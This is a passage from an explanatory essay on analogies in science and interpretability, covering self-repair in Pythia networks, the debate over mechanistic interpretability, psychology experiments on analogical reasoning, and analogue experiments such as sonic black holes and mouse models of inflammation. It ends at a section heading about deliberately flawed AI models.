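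This correction matters when researchers explain a layer by what it writes, because the next layer may erase part of that output. It develops during training and is strongest on words and symbols that depend on context, such as digits, dates and line breaks. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, the older family of networks in which researchers first noticed backup heads, so anyone studying only GPT-2 would have missed it.

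### Does self-repair carry over to larger networks?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia networks of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with Mary. Retrieval heads raise Mary's score above John's, and suppression heads lower the score of the name the network is about to predict. The researchers removed a similar contribution from the retrieval heads of each network. They then repeated the test with selected backup heads and the suppression heads held at their normal output, so that these heads could not react.

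| Weights in the network | Contribution removed (logits) | Loss at the output | Loss when the chosen heads cannot react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller networks did slightly better after the damage, while the largest lost more than two-thirds of what had been removed. When the damage was smaller, at 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter network again recovered fully, and the 12-billion-parameter network still lost about 0.38 logits. Someone who ablated retrieval heads only in a small network would conclude that they hardly matter, which is wrong for the large network.

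One reason is that the smallest network has more suppression to release. Its suppression heads normally subtract 1.1 logits, a quarter of Mary's lead, while those in the largest subtract 0.2, or 5 per cent. The networks also differ in how many backup heads make up most of the helpful response, with one at 1 billion weights and 34 at 12 billion. In the largest network, the net response of the attention heads was 0.07 logits, but preventing the chosen backups from reacting increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suspect that many responses cancel one another, but have not tested this. Their prompts all follow a few templates, and they had only one trained network of each size, so the differences may not hold for other tasks.

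*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair outside language models, in networks that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a layer often reduced the accuracy of the intermediate result, but later layers then recovered much of the loss. One of these networks, TabPFN 2.5, usually did not recover from damage to its early layers.

### Are networks too complex for mechanistic explanation?

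In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should scale back attempts to explain networks through neurons and circuits. They compare networks to the brain and the weather, which have "countless weak nonlinear connections" and behave in ways that smaller collections of the same parts do not. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict rain by following molecules. The example of the 4,950 weak pairs shows why this worry is reasonable, but it also shows that whether explanations through neurons and circuits can work depends on how many connections matter at once, which nobody can determine from the size of a network.

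The weights of an advanced network fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. Their compression argument is that if a paragraph could capture what the network does, engineers could presumably have built something much simpler. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a whole network, but it is less persuasive for a single behaviour, since an explanation need not contain enough information to rebuild the system. For example, the argument for a magnet's critical exponent fits on a few pages, which don't contain enough detail to reconstruct the magnet.

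Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument when they say that short explanations lose unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An interaction that matters in only one of the 1,024 combinations of ten factors adds very little to the variance, so an explanation can leave it out and still fit almost all of the data. They also cite earlier interpretability research in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding part of a circuit in a network with 70 billion weights. The parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

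They also argue that single components must explain little, because networks often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. But an airliner can fly on one engine, and its engines still help explain how it flies. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important parts of a network may be more robust to ablation, and researchers can sometimes work out why the behaviour survives, as they did with the counterweights.

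Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and then strengthen or suppress. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic explanation does not have to begin at the lowest level. A biologist can explain an animal through its organs, an organ through its cells and a cell through its molecules, and each explanation describes a mechanism. They therefore reject the charge that the field is reductionist. They also criticise a phrase about carving networks "at their joints" in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Williams and colleagues think that there is no single true way to divide a network, and that the best way depends on what someone wants to explain or control.

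This reply answers the charge of reductionism, but it does not show that networks contain, at any level, mechanisms that people can follow. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the existence of such mechanisms an assumption, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the search for them, also treat it as a conjecture. If several circuits fit the same network equally well, researchers will find it hard to say which one explains the network.

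Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that networks are complex but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They think networks are hard to understand, even though researchers can see every weight, because the data, architecture and training rule interact. They propose looking for simple laws about aggregate quantities, as statistical mechanics does for gases, without following every part.

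One example is a model with a single weight, *x*. If the error near its lowest point is *ax*²/2, where *a* is the curvature, then the slope is *ax*, and a training step of size η changes the weight from *x* to (1 − η*a*)*x*. With η = 0.1 and *a* = 15, each step multiplies *x* by −0.5, so the weight approaches zero. With *a* = 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it swings further from zero each time. The boundary is at *a* = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks with this rule, using all the data at each step, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Training does not diverge because the error surface of a real network is not a simple parabola, and the swings push the weights towards flatter regions.

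So a model with one weight predicts a number that researchers can measure in a real network. This shows that interacting parts can produce simple behaviour, but it does not explain why a network answers "Mary". Simon and colleagues concede that such a theory will be too low-level to deal with meaning. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and think the two approaches need each other. They also warn that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, and expect building up to language models to take considerable time.

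Simon and colleagues suggest that such a theory could test assumptions that interpretability researchers make, for example that complex computations are built from simpler modules and that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The second assumption, sparsity, would make interactions much easier to handle. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, but if only ten are active on a typical input, someone explaining that input has 45 pairs to consider. Simon and colleagues leave open, among other problems, when sparsity holds and whether it follows from the way networks learn.

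## Experiments on people: what analogies do to understanding

Counting interactions shows how much a simple picture leaves out, but not how people use it. They may carry over the wrong parts of a good analogy, misunderstand the familiar system it starts from, or fail to think of it when it would help. Psychologists have studied all three problems since about 1980, mostly in experiments on students.

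### Which features people carry over

Structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner developed in the early 1980s, describes an analogy as a match between two systems of objects. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) illustrates this by comparing an atom to the solar system, with the nucleus matched to the sun and the electrons to the planets. An attribute is a property of one object, such as the sun's yellow colour, while a relation connects two or more, as when the sun attracts a planet. According to the theory, people carry over relations but not attributes, so they take the comparison to mean that the nucleus attracts the electrons, not that it is yellow.

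People don't carry over every relation, however. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner proposes that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass affects how strongly bodies attract each other and which one moves more, while heat affects neither. The connected system is sometimes an equation. Gravity between masses *m* and *m*′ at distance *R* is proportional to *mm*′/*R*², and the electrical attraction between charges *q* and *q*′ is proportional to *qq*′/*R*². But the sun's mass corresponds to the charge of the nucleus in the force law, and to the mass of the nucleus in explaining why the electron does most of the moving.

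The theory explains which conclusions people are likely to draw, but those conclusions may be false, as they were with Descartes' grooved particles, which also formed a closely connected system. Gentner and Gentner treat each relation a person carries over as tentative until it is checked against the target. Some will turn out to belong to what Hesse called the negative analogy.

### Flowing water and moving crowds

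Gentner and Gentner wanted to know whether people reason with analogies or only borrow words such as "flow". They chose electricity because people commonly picture it either as water in pipes or as a crowd moving along a passage. One person they interviewed called the particles "little devils" that you can trick into going where you want.

Current equals voltage divided by resistance, so a 6-volt battery drives 2 amps through a 3-ohm resistor. How a second battery or resistor changes the current depends on whether it is connected in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

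| Circuit | Current in amps | Water picture | Crowd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 2 | A tank feeding a narrow pipe | A crowd pushing through a gate |
| Two batteries in series | 4 | Stacked tanks, with twice the height and pressure | No clear counterpart |
| Two batteries in parallel | 2 | Tanks side by side, with the same height and pressure | No clear counterpart |
| Two resistors in series | 1 | Two obstacles | Two gates, one after the other |
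| Two resistors in parallel | 4 | Seems to be two obstacles again, which suggests less flow | Two gates side by side, which let twice as many through |

Gentner and Gentner therefore predicted that people who pictured electricity as water would do better on problems about batteries, and people who pictured it as crowds would do better on problems about resistors. In their first experiment, 36 school and college students compared the current in each circuit with that in the simple one, and then said how they had pictured electricity. Only 15 had used one picture throughout and met the other conditions for inclusion. Seven of them had pictured water and eight had pictured crowds, and their errors followed the predicted pattern.

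This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Gentner and Gentner report a test statistic of 4.53 as significant at the 5 per cent level, but with so few people the threshold was 4.67. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so some other difference between the groups could have caused both their choices and their errors.

The second experiment dealt with the problem of choice by teaching each of 18 students one of three pictures. In one, a loudspeaker urged a crowd of mice through gates. The other two used water, driven either by a pump or by the height of a reservoir. The mouse group said in 93 per cent of their answers about parallel resistors that the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63 per cent for the two water groups together. But "at least as large" includes "the same", which is wrong. On a second task, where only a larger current counted as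 right, the mouse group scored 71 per cent and the water groups 50 and 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The prediction that the reservoir group would do best on parallel batteries was wrong. That group got only 40 per cent right on the first task, against 64 per cent for the mouse group. The mouse group was also well ahead on the second task.

Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason when they asked the same students about the familiar systems. The reservoir group answered only 35 per cent of the questions about water flow correctly. Many people think that water rushes out of the source and weakens along the pipe, and they think the same of current. Understanding water correctly would have led the students to the right answer about parallel resistors, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one. Instead, they applied their mistaken ideas about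 water to electricity. A teacher who uses a physically correct analogy therefore still has to find out what the students believe about water flow.

### Knowing an analogy without using it

People in these experiments either already had an analogy or received one with the problem. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked whether people find a useful analogy in their own memory, using a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

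Before trying the tumour problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it is mined so that a small group can pass but an army would set off the mines. He sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together. Without a story, only 8 per cent of 50 students solved the problem. Of 47 students who read about the general and heard that the story might help, 76 per cent solved it at least partly. In another version, the general moves his troops in the same way, but to put on a parade for a dictator. Only 49 per cent of the 45 students who read this version solved the problem at least partly. Both stories have soldiers, roads and a fortress, but only the attack has a target that a large force cannot safely reach, so the result fits Gentner's emphasis on connected relations.

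People did much worse when nobody mentioned the connection. Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, before giving them the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 who received a hint that one of the stories might help solved the problem. Only three of the 15 who received no hint did, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

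Of 37 other students who memorised only the fortress story, 14 found the solution without a hint, and 12 more found it after one. More of them found it without a hint than in the group that had also memorised unrelated stories, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the original comparison and again found that a hint made a significant difference.

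Despite this result, beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often work from earlier examples, as Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note. They add that people use analogies unprompted much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look different. Even when people have an analogy, it doesn't always help. Gick and Holyoak describe a 1974 study by Reed, Ernst and Banerji in which practice on one river-crossing puzzle helped people with a matching one only if they learned which parts corresponded.

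The analogy that helped students solve the tumour problem also reduced the number of other solutions they proposed, from an average of 2.1 among those who read no story to 1.2 among those who read about the attack. Of the students who read no story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue directly, for instance by making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 per cent of those who read about the attack.

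An unsuitable analogy could suggest a bad solution. In another experiment, students first had to work out for themselves how the general might take the fortress, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Ten of those 24 later proposed spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of the other 21. This would not work, because the healthy tissue in the path still receives as much radiation as the tumour. Some students may have known this, since the instructions asked for every idea, including rejected ones.

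### Medical students and the failing heart

The fortress puzzle takes minutes and requires only one insight. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, found lasting errors among medical students who had already taken courses on the heart. They blame these errors on relying too heavily on a single analogy. The analogies came from teachers, textbooks and the students themselves.

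Their main example begins with a single muscle fibre from an arm or leg. In the laboratory, stretching the fibre increases the force it can produce, up to a plateau, after which more stretching weakens it. The whole heart follows a similar curve at first, pumping out more blood when it fills with more. Many students assume that the heart's curve must also fall at the end. They then explain heart failure as overstretching: the heart fills too much and weakens, so blood collects and stretches it further.

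According to Spiro and colleagues, a living heart cannot reach such a falling section, because other structures stop its fibres from stretching that far. Heart failure begins when the processes that activate the muscle break down, and the heart enlarges in response. The students, like some physicians and popular medical textbooks, have therefore reversed cause and effect.

Students adopt this analogy largely on their own, and it is convincing because several things seem to support it: volume resembles length, both curves rise to a plateau, both tissues are called muscle, and a failing heart is enlarged. The important difference is that limb muscle always works at full activation and the heart does not, so students who reason from limb muscle never ask whether the heart's activation has changed. They also assume that the whole organ behaves like one of its fibres, which ignores any interaction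 between the fibres and their surroundings.

Spiro and colleagues list eight ways in which an analogy can mislead, each with a medical example:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A feature of the familiar system misleads indirectly | Students know that blood vessels stretch, but after learning about rigid pipes they still treat friction-like resistance as the only thing that opposes flow |
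| The familiar system lacks something important | Household water has steady pressure, so students forget that each heartbeat accelerates the blood |
| Students add a feature that the target lacks | The falling end of the muscle fibre's curve |
| Students copy a value that differs in the target | Full activation in limb muscle, variable activation in the heart |
| The analogy describes appearance but not cause | A failing heart looks like a baggy balloon, so students suppose that stretching caused the failure |
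| The analogy has the wrong level of detail | Soap bubbles stand for air sacs in the lung, but the important difference is inside the bubble's wall |
| A technical word keeps its everyday meaning | Students take a vessel's "compliance", its stretchiness, as giving way or obeying orders |
| Loose description has misleading associations | Blood that "pools" in the veins sounds as if it has left the circulation |

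They found these errors in open-ended discussions with students and call them common, but give no percentages. The list therefore shows how analogies can mislead, but not how often they do or whether a student without the analogy would have understood the heart any better.

Teachers can try to prevent such errors by pointing out where the analogy stops. Gray and Holyoak (2021) are fairly optimistic about this. They think comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen can still be valuable if the instructor recognises the comparison's shortcomings, such as the fact that kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two. Spiro and colleagues agree that analogies help beginners, but found that advanced students often kept the simple picture even after teachers and textbooks had explained its limits.

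They propose adding analogies that correct the first. Students often learn to picture the parts that produce force inside a muscle as a rowing crew, with tiny arms for oars. This image shows the anatomy well but wrongly suggests that all the arms pull together and that they could get tangled. Two crews facing each other show that the pull is towards the middle. A turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together, shows that there is a limit to shortening. A woven finger trap shows how the covering gets thinner and finally stops stretching. A galley where an officer calls out which rowers should pull shows that only some of the arms work on each stroke. Students overlay these images and focus on whichever one suits the question.

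This seems sensible, but Spiro and colleagues had not completed formal tests of the overlaid images and offered only informal evidence that people can manage them. The method also depends on a teacher who already knows how muscle works and can see what each picture gets wrong. Scientists studying something they do not yet understand have no such teacher, and their pictures may agree only because they share a mistake.

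### When nobody is in charge

The psychologist Michelene Chi has studied processes that have no leading cause. For example, a drop of dye in a glass of water spreads until the colour is even. Students often say that the dye molecules want to reach the clear water, or that they move away because they are crowded, and that they stop once the colour is even.

Each molecule moves at random. Suppose there are 100 dye molecules in the left half of the glass and 20 in the right, and each has a 10 per cent chance of crossing in the next second. On average, ten cross to the right and two to the left, so the right half gains eight, although a molecule in either half is equally likely to cross. When there are 60 in each half, six cross each way every second on average, so the molecules keep moving but the colour no longer changes.

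In 2012 Chi and her colleagues argued that students misunderstand diffusion because they think of it as a story, in which one thing acts on another in a series of steps. That pattern fits the circulation of the blood but not diffusion or natural selection, where the visible change is the combined result of many separate events. When the researchers taught students about this other kind of cause directly, the students learned more about diffusion. Picturing a moving crowd could make the mistake more likely, since people in crowds, unlike molecules, have destinations.

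Chi's explanation is more controversial than the errors themselves. In 2010 Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish objected to her earlier proposal that learners place physical concepts in the wrong basic category and find it hard to move them. They argued that both experts and beginners switch between categories, often productively. A physicist may speak of heat flowing like a substance and then calculate with the motion of molecules. On this view, students can keep these ways of talking but need to learn when each stops being useful.

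### Feeling that one understands

People could protect themselves from bad explanations if they noticed when they did not understand something. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

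The illusion is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) summarises research finding that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. Someone recalling a recipe soon notices a missing step, but someone who sees a key turn in a lock may feel that they know what happens inside.

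The basic effect has held up better than one of its proposed uses. A 2013 study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became less extreme about political policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate this in 2021, their participants also said they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but their opinions did not become more moderate. So realising that an explanation has gaps may have little effect on what someone believes.

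Tests of AI explanations have found a similar gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they perform. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) asked people to predict the outputs of trained classifiers, with and without several kinds of automatic explanation. They found clear evidence of improvement in only a few cases, and people's ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations helped. Predicting outputs is a more demanding test than judging whether an explanation seems clear, because people have to apply the explanation to new inputs.

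People who can predict a system's output may still fail to notice its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested people with formulas that estimated the prices of New York apartments. People who could see a short formula were better at predicting its estimates. But when it gave a poor estimate for an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were sometimes less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them.

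More recently, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The language model wrote these explanations, and the earlier experiments used much simpler systems, so none of the studies directly tested accounts of features or circuits. The results are still a reason to test such accounts by prediction, because people's sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had in all three kinds of task.

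### From students to experts

Most of these participants were beginners who had a few minutes and no way to check their answers. Gentner and Gentner's students learned their model of electricity from a single page. A physicist has equations, instruments and colleagues who disagree, and can spend years finding out where an analogy fails. So the experiments can show that people easily make an error, and sometimes what causes it, but not how often it persists in professional research.

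Studies of people with more training suggest that experience helps but doesn't remove every problem. Borges interviewed Brazilian students, teachers, engineers and people who work with electricity every day, and found four models of current that may form a progression. But he compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so the better models could reflect who becomes an engineer as well as what engineers learn.

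In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at molecular biology laboratories. The scientists often used analogies without any hint, but they mostly compared their experiments with others in biology and rarely turned to distant fields to solve a problem. This fits Catrambone and Holyoak's point about similar cases and suggests that the fortress puzzle tests an unusual kind of analogy.

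Experts can also fall back on the kind of thinking that Chi found in students. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked professional physical scientists to judge statements that wrongly give nature a purpose, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The scientists accepted more of these statements when they had to answer quickly. Their training helped when they had enough time, but it had not replaced the earlier habit.

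*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overrate their understanding as other people do. That is plausible, but it is extrapolated from experiments on ordinary people rather than on scientists. For interpretability, a direct test would have researchers rate how well they understand a network, predict its behaviour on new inputs, and then rate their understanding again after seeing the results.

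## Stand-in systems: black holes in fluids, laboratory mice and deliberately flawed AI models

Physicists cannot experiment on a black hole, and doctors may not burn patients to study inflammation. In such cases scientists often experiment on a stand-in, called an analogue system. AI safety researchers do this when they train a network to misbehave so that they can study a flaw before it appears in a network people rely on.

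Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, distinguishes internal from external validity. An experiment is internally valid if the experimenters learn about the system in front of them, without outside interference, and externally valid if they also learn something about the systems they are interested in. Good apparatus and many repetitions can secure internal validity, but external validity needs a different kind of evidence.

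### Sound that cannot escape

Nothing, not even light, can escape from inside a black hole's horizon. Yet in 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should give off faint radiation, as a warm body does. Physics Today's *Tabletop measurements of Hawking radiation* gives the temperature for a black hole with the mass of the Sun as around 100 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The microwave radiation that fills space is at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so it drowns out the black hole's radiation.

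*Experimental Black-Hole Evaporation?* (Unruh, 1981) showed that a flowing fluid can have a horizon that traps sound, much as a black hole's horizon traps light. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) illustrates this with a loudspeaker under the drain of a bath. If the water runs down faster than sound can travel up through it, no sound gets out. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, using "dumb" in its old sense of "mute".

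Unruh took the ordinary equations for a fluid without whirlpools and asked how a small disturbance moves through a steady flow. He found that it obeys the same equation as a simple wave near a black hole. With a suitable choice of coordinates, one quantity in each equation determines where the horizon lies:

fluid: *c*² − *v*²

black hole: *c*² − 2*GM*/*r*

For the fluid, *c* is the speed of sound and *v* the speed of the flow. For the black hole, *c* is the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *r* the distance from the centre. An outgoing wave stands still where the quantity is zero. This happens in the fluid where the flow reaches the speed of sound, and in the black hole at *r* = 2*GM*/*c*², which is about 3 kilometres for the mass of the Sun.

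Hawking's reasoning then predicts a faint hiss of sound from the fluid's horizon, with a temperature *T* given by

*kT* = (ħ/2π) × d(*v* − *c*)/d*x*

*k* is the constant from the Ising model, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the last factor is how steeply the flow speed rises relative to the speed of sound at the horizon. Even if the flow gains 300 metres per second within a millimetre, the temperature is less than a millionth of a degree. Unruh thought turbulence would probably hide the effect, though he expected the experiment to be much easier than making a tiny black hole. He later recalled in *Experimental black hole evaporation* that he had fought the journal's editors to keep the question mark in his title.

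A fluid can also help physicists test a weak point in Hawking's derivation. If we trace the outgoing waves back towards the horizon, their wavelengths get shorter without limit and eventually become too short for anyone to trust the equations. The equations for a fluid fail at short wavelengths too, because a fluid consists of atoms. But physicists know how atoms behave, so they can find out whether the fluid still produces the radiation despite this failure.

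### Two experiments with cold atoms

Jeff Steinhauer, at the Technion in Haifa, built a dumb hole from a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share one quantum state. Sound crosses this gas at less than a millimetre per second, so the gas can be made to flow faster than sound. A laser creates a step in the energy of the atoms and sweeps it along the gas. Relative to the step, the gas approaches at 0.24 millimetres per second, slower than the speed of sound there, which is 0.57. Beyond the step, the gas flows away at 1.02 while sound travels at 0.25, so sound on that side can never get back to the step.

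According to Hawking's theory, particles appear in pairs, one on each side of the horizon. Steinhauer (2015), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, looked for pairs of phonons, the smallest units of sound. He ran the experiment 4,600 times over six days and compared tiny variations in density on the two sides. He found that the density varied together at points that sound from the horizon would reach at the same moment. The radiation had a temperature of 1.2 nanokelvin (billionths of a degree above absolute zero), slightly above the predicted maximum of about 0.85 to 1.09 nanokelvin, but the long-wavelength pairs were weaker than predicted by a factor of about 3.6.

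Ulf Leonhardt, who studies similar effects in optical fibres, disputed this result. He re-analysed the data and told Physics World, in *Thermal spectrum of analogue black hole*, that Steinhauer had seen a statistical artefact. Steinhauer's group spent almost three years making 21 improvements to the apparatus and then repeated the experiment.

This time they also made the horizon less steep. Sound in a condensate behaves like light only at long wavelengths, where every wave travels at the same speed, so the temperature formula should be accurate in their gas only up to about 0.4 nK. In *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) measured the density of the gas near the horizon and calculated a temperature of 0.35 nK. They then plotted the spectrum that the theory gives at that temperature, with no free parameter to adjust,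 and the measured correlations agreed with it closely. They compared the two curves directly and did not fit a separate temperature to the radiation.

| Experiment | Runs | Predicted temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhauer | 4,600 | At most about 0.85 to 1.09 nK | 1.2 nK |
| Muñoz de Nova and colleagues | 7,400 | 0.35 nK | A spectrum that fits 0.35 nK |

The later experiment convinced Leonhardt. It is good evidence that a horizon in this gas radiates as Hawking's mathematics predicts, which makes the experiment internally valid. Physicists disagree sharply about whether it is also evidence about black holes. Steinhauer has spoken of experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, while the physicist Daniel Harlow has called such experiments amusing feats of engineering that will not teach us anything about black holes.

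### Can a fluid confirm anything about a black hole?

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that observing an effect in a gas can help confirm that black holes produce it too, on two conditions. Physicists need an argument for universality, meaning that the effect doesn't depend on small-scale details, such as renormalisation provides for magnets. They also need to see the effect in several materials with different details. A shared equation is not enough because the gas and the black hole differ at small scales, where the equation may fail.

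Researchers have made some progress on the second condition. In *Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (2010), Weinfurtner, Tedford and colleagues used waves on the surface of a water channel, with an obstacle shaped like an aeroplane wing to speed up the flow. Water is turbulent and viscous, so an effect that appears even there probably doesn't depend on delicate conditions. But they stimulated the emission by sending in waves, whereas a black hole would have to radiate spontaneously, as the condensate does. Dardashti and colleagues did not claim that anyone had yet met both conditions.

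Crowther and colleagues object that the argument is circular because it assumes that Hawking's model describes real black holes, which nobody has been able to check. Experiments on fluids can show that anything the model describes will radiate, but physicists wanted to know whether the model describes black holes. A pendulum and an electric circuit also share an equation, but anyone who doubts that it holds for pendulums can test it on one.

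They also point out that the best-known calculation for universality assumes that one state of motion is special at the smallest scales. Ordinary experiments have made this unlikely. Dardashti and colleagues could rely on a different calculation, but the example shows that an argument for universality may work for fluids and fail for gravity.

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) restates the argument in terms of probability, without assuming that Hawking's model is right. Suppose a physicist thinks universality has a 50 per cent chance of holding. She gives Hawking's model a 60 per cent chance of describing black holes if universality holds and a 20 per cent chance if it does not, so her overall confidence in the model is 40 per cent. A laboratory then detects the radiation in a fluid, a result she considered three times as likely if universality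 holds as if it does not. Her confidence rises to 75 per cent in universality and 50 per cent in the model.

Further experiments can raise her confidence in the model, but never above 60 per cent, because that is how confident she would be if she were certain of universality. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues find the same levelling off in their general analysis. A physicist who thought the model equally likely with or without universality would stay at 40 per cent whatever the experiments showed.

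Crowther and colleagues reply that to link universality to black holes at all is to assume, with some probability, what the experiments were meant to establish. They find it absurd that more and more laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes without anyone observing one. "Circular" seems too strong a word for the probabilistic version of the argument, because a physicist can think the link plausible without having assumed that black holes radiate. But they are right that the argument depends on her opinions about gravity. The figures of 60 and 20 per cent came from those opinions, and no experiment on a fluid can correct them.

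Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, take a position between the two. They treat the experiments as ordinary material analogies in Hesse's sense, and think such analogies can confirm a hypothesis without having any special status. Crowther and colleagues also see nothing special in the experiments, and say that anyone who denies that analogies can confirm hypotheses must also deny that dumb-hole experiments can. They still value the experiments as proofs of concept and as a way to explore what the equations imply.

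A good match on temperature may also do little to answer the questions physicists care about most. James Anglin, a theorist who admires the later experiment, told Physics World that the important mysteries concern how the radiation acts back on the black hole, for example whether the hole shrinks and what happens to the information inside. Hawking's calculation leaves out this effect, and so does a test that confirms the calculation. Anglin would like experimenters to let such effects disturb a sonic black hole and observe the damage.

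### The same mice, opposite conclusions

Medical researchers can compare mice with humans, but they have still disagreed about how alike the two are. In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues compared about 5,000 human genes involved in inflammation with the corresponding mouse genes, looking at burns, serious injuries and bacterial toxin in the blood. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary from the same year, describes the correlation between the two species as virtually absent.

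In 2015 Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa re-analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* reports that one group said mouse models "poorly" mimic human inflammatory diseases, while the other said they "greatly" mimic them.

The two teams got different results because they counted different genes. According to *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs*, Seok and colleagues included the genes that changed in human patients, regardless of how those genes changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa included only the genes that changed significantly in both species.

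An invented example shows how much the result depends on which genes we count. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 200 of them also change clearly, 160 in the same direction as in patients and 40 in the opposite direction. The other 800 drift only slightly and at random, so about 400 of them move the same way as in patients. The direction then matches for about 560 of the 1,000 genes, or 56 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. Among the 200 that changed clearly, the match is 80 per cent.

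Both percentages are correct. Takao and Miyakawa chose only genes that change in both species. About half of those 200 genes would change in the same direction if the two responses were unrelated, so the agreement they found is evidence of a real likeness. But their choice leaves out every gene that responds in patients and not in mice, and those genes are one of the main ways a mouse could mislead a drug developer.

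Someone testing a drug on mice needs a different figure, the share of gene changes in mice that also occur in patients in the same direction. Suppose 600 genes change clearly in the mice, including the 200 that also change in patients. Only 160 of the 600, or 27 per cent, then change in the same direction in patients. The researcher cannot use Takao and Miyakawa's rule to pick out these reliable changes, because the rule requires the human results.

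Other evidence also suggests that these mice have been poor guides. *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models* reports that treatments developed in animals have failed to suppress inflammation in severely injured patients in more than 150 clinical trials. It attributes these failures only partly to molecular differences between the species, and a drug can also fail because of its dose or timing. The genetic comparison was also uneven, because the patients were a varied group and the mice all came from a single inbred strain.

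Whether a mouse is a good stand-in for a person depends on the disease and on the response someone wants to predict. Schaumann's guess about meperidine, which began with an observation of mouse tails, turned out to be right for people, so the commentary on Seok's study goes much too far in claiming there is no reason to expect a better correlation in any other field.

Comparing whole groups of genes that work together can reduce the influence of the researcher's choice. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model* exposed mouse cells to a bacterial toxin and found that the genes that responded included significantly more genes linked to human sepsis than expected by chance. That is a low standard. If 5 per cent of all genes are linked to human sepsis, a set in which 10 per cent are linked can easily pass a significance test, although the other 90 per cent are not. The match also depended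 on timing, since only one of the gene clusters compared, the one that became more active after an hour, was rich in genes from several well-known inflammation pathways.

### Networks with a deliberate flaw

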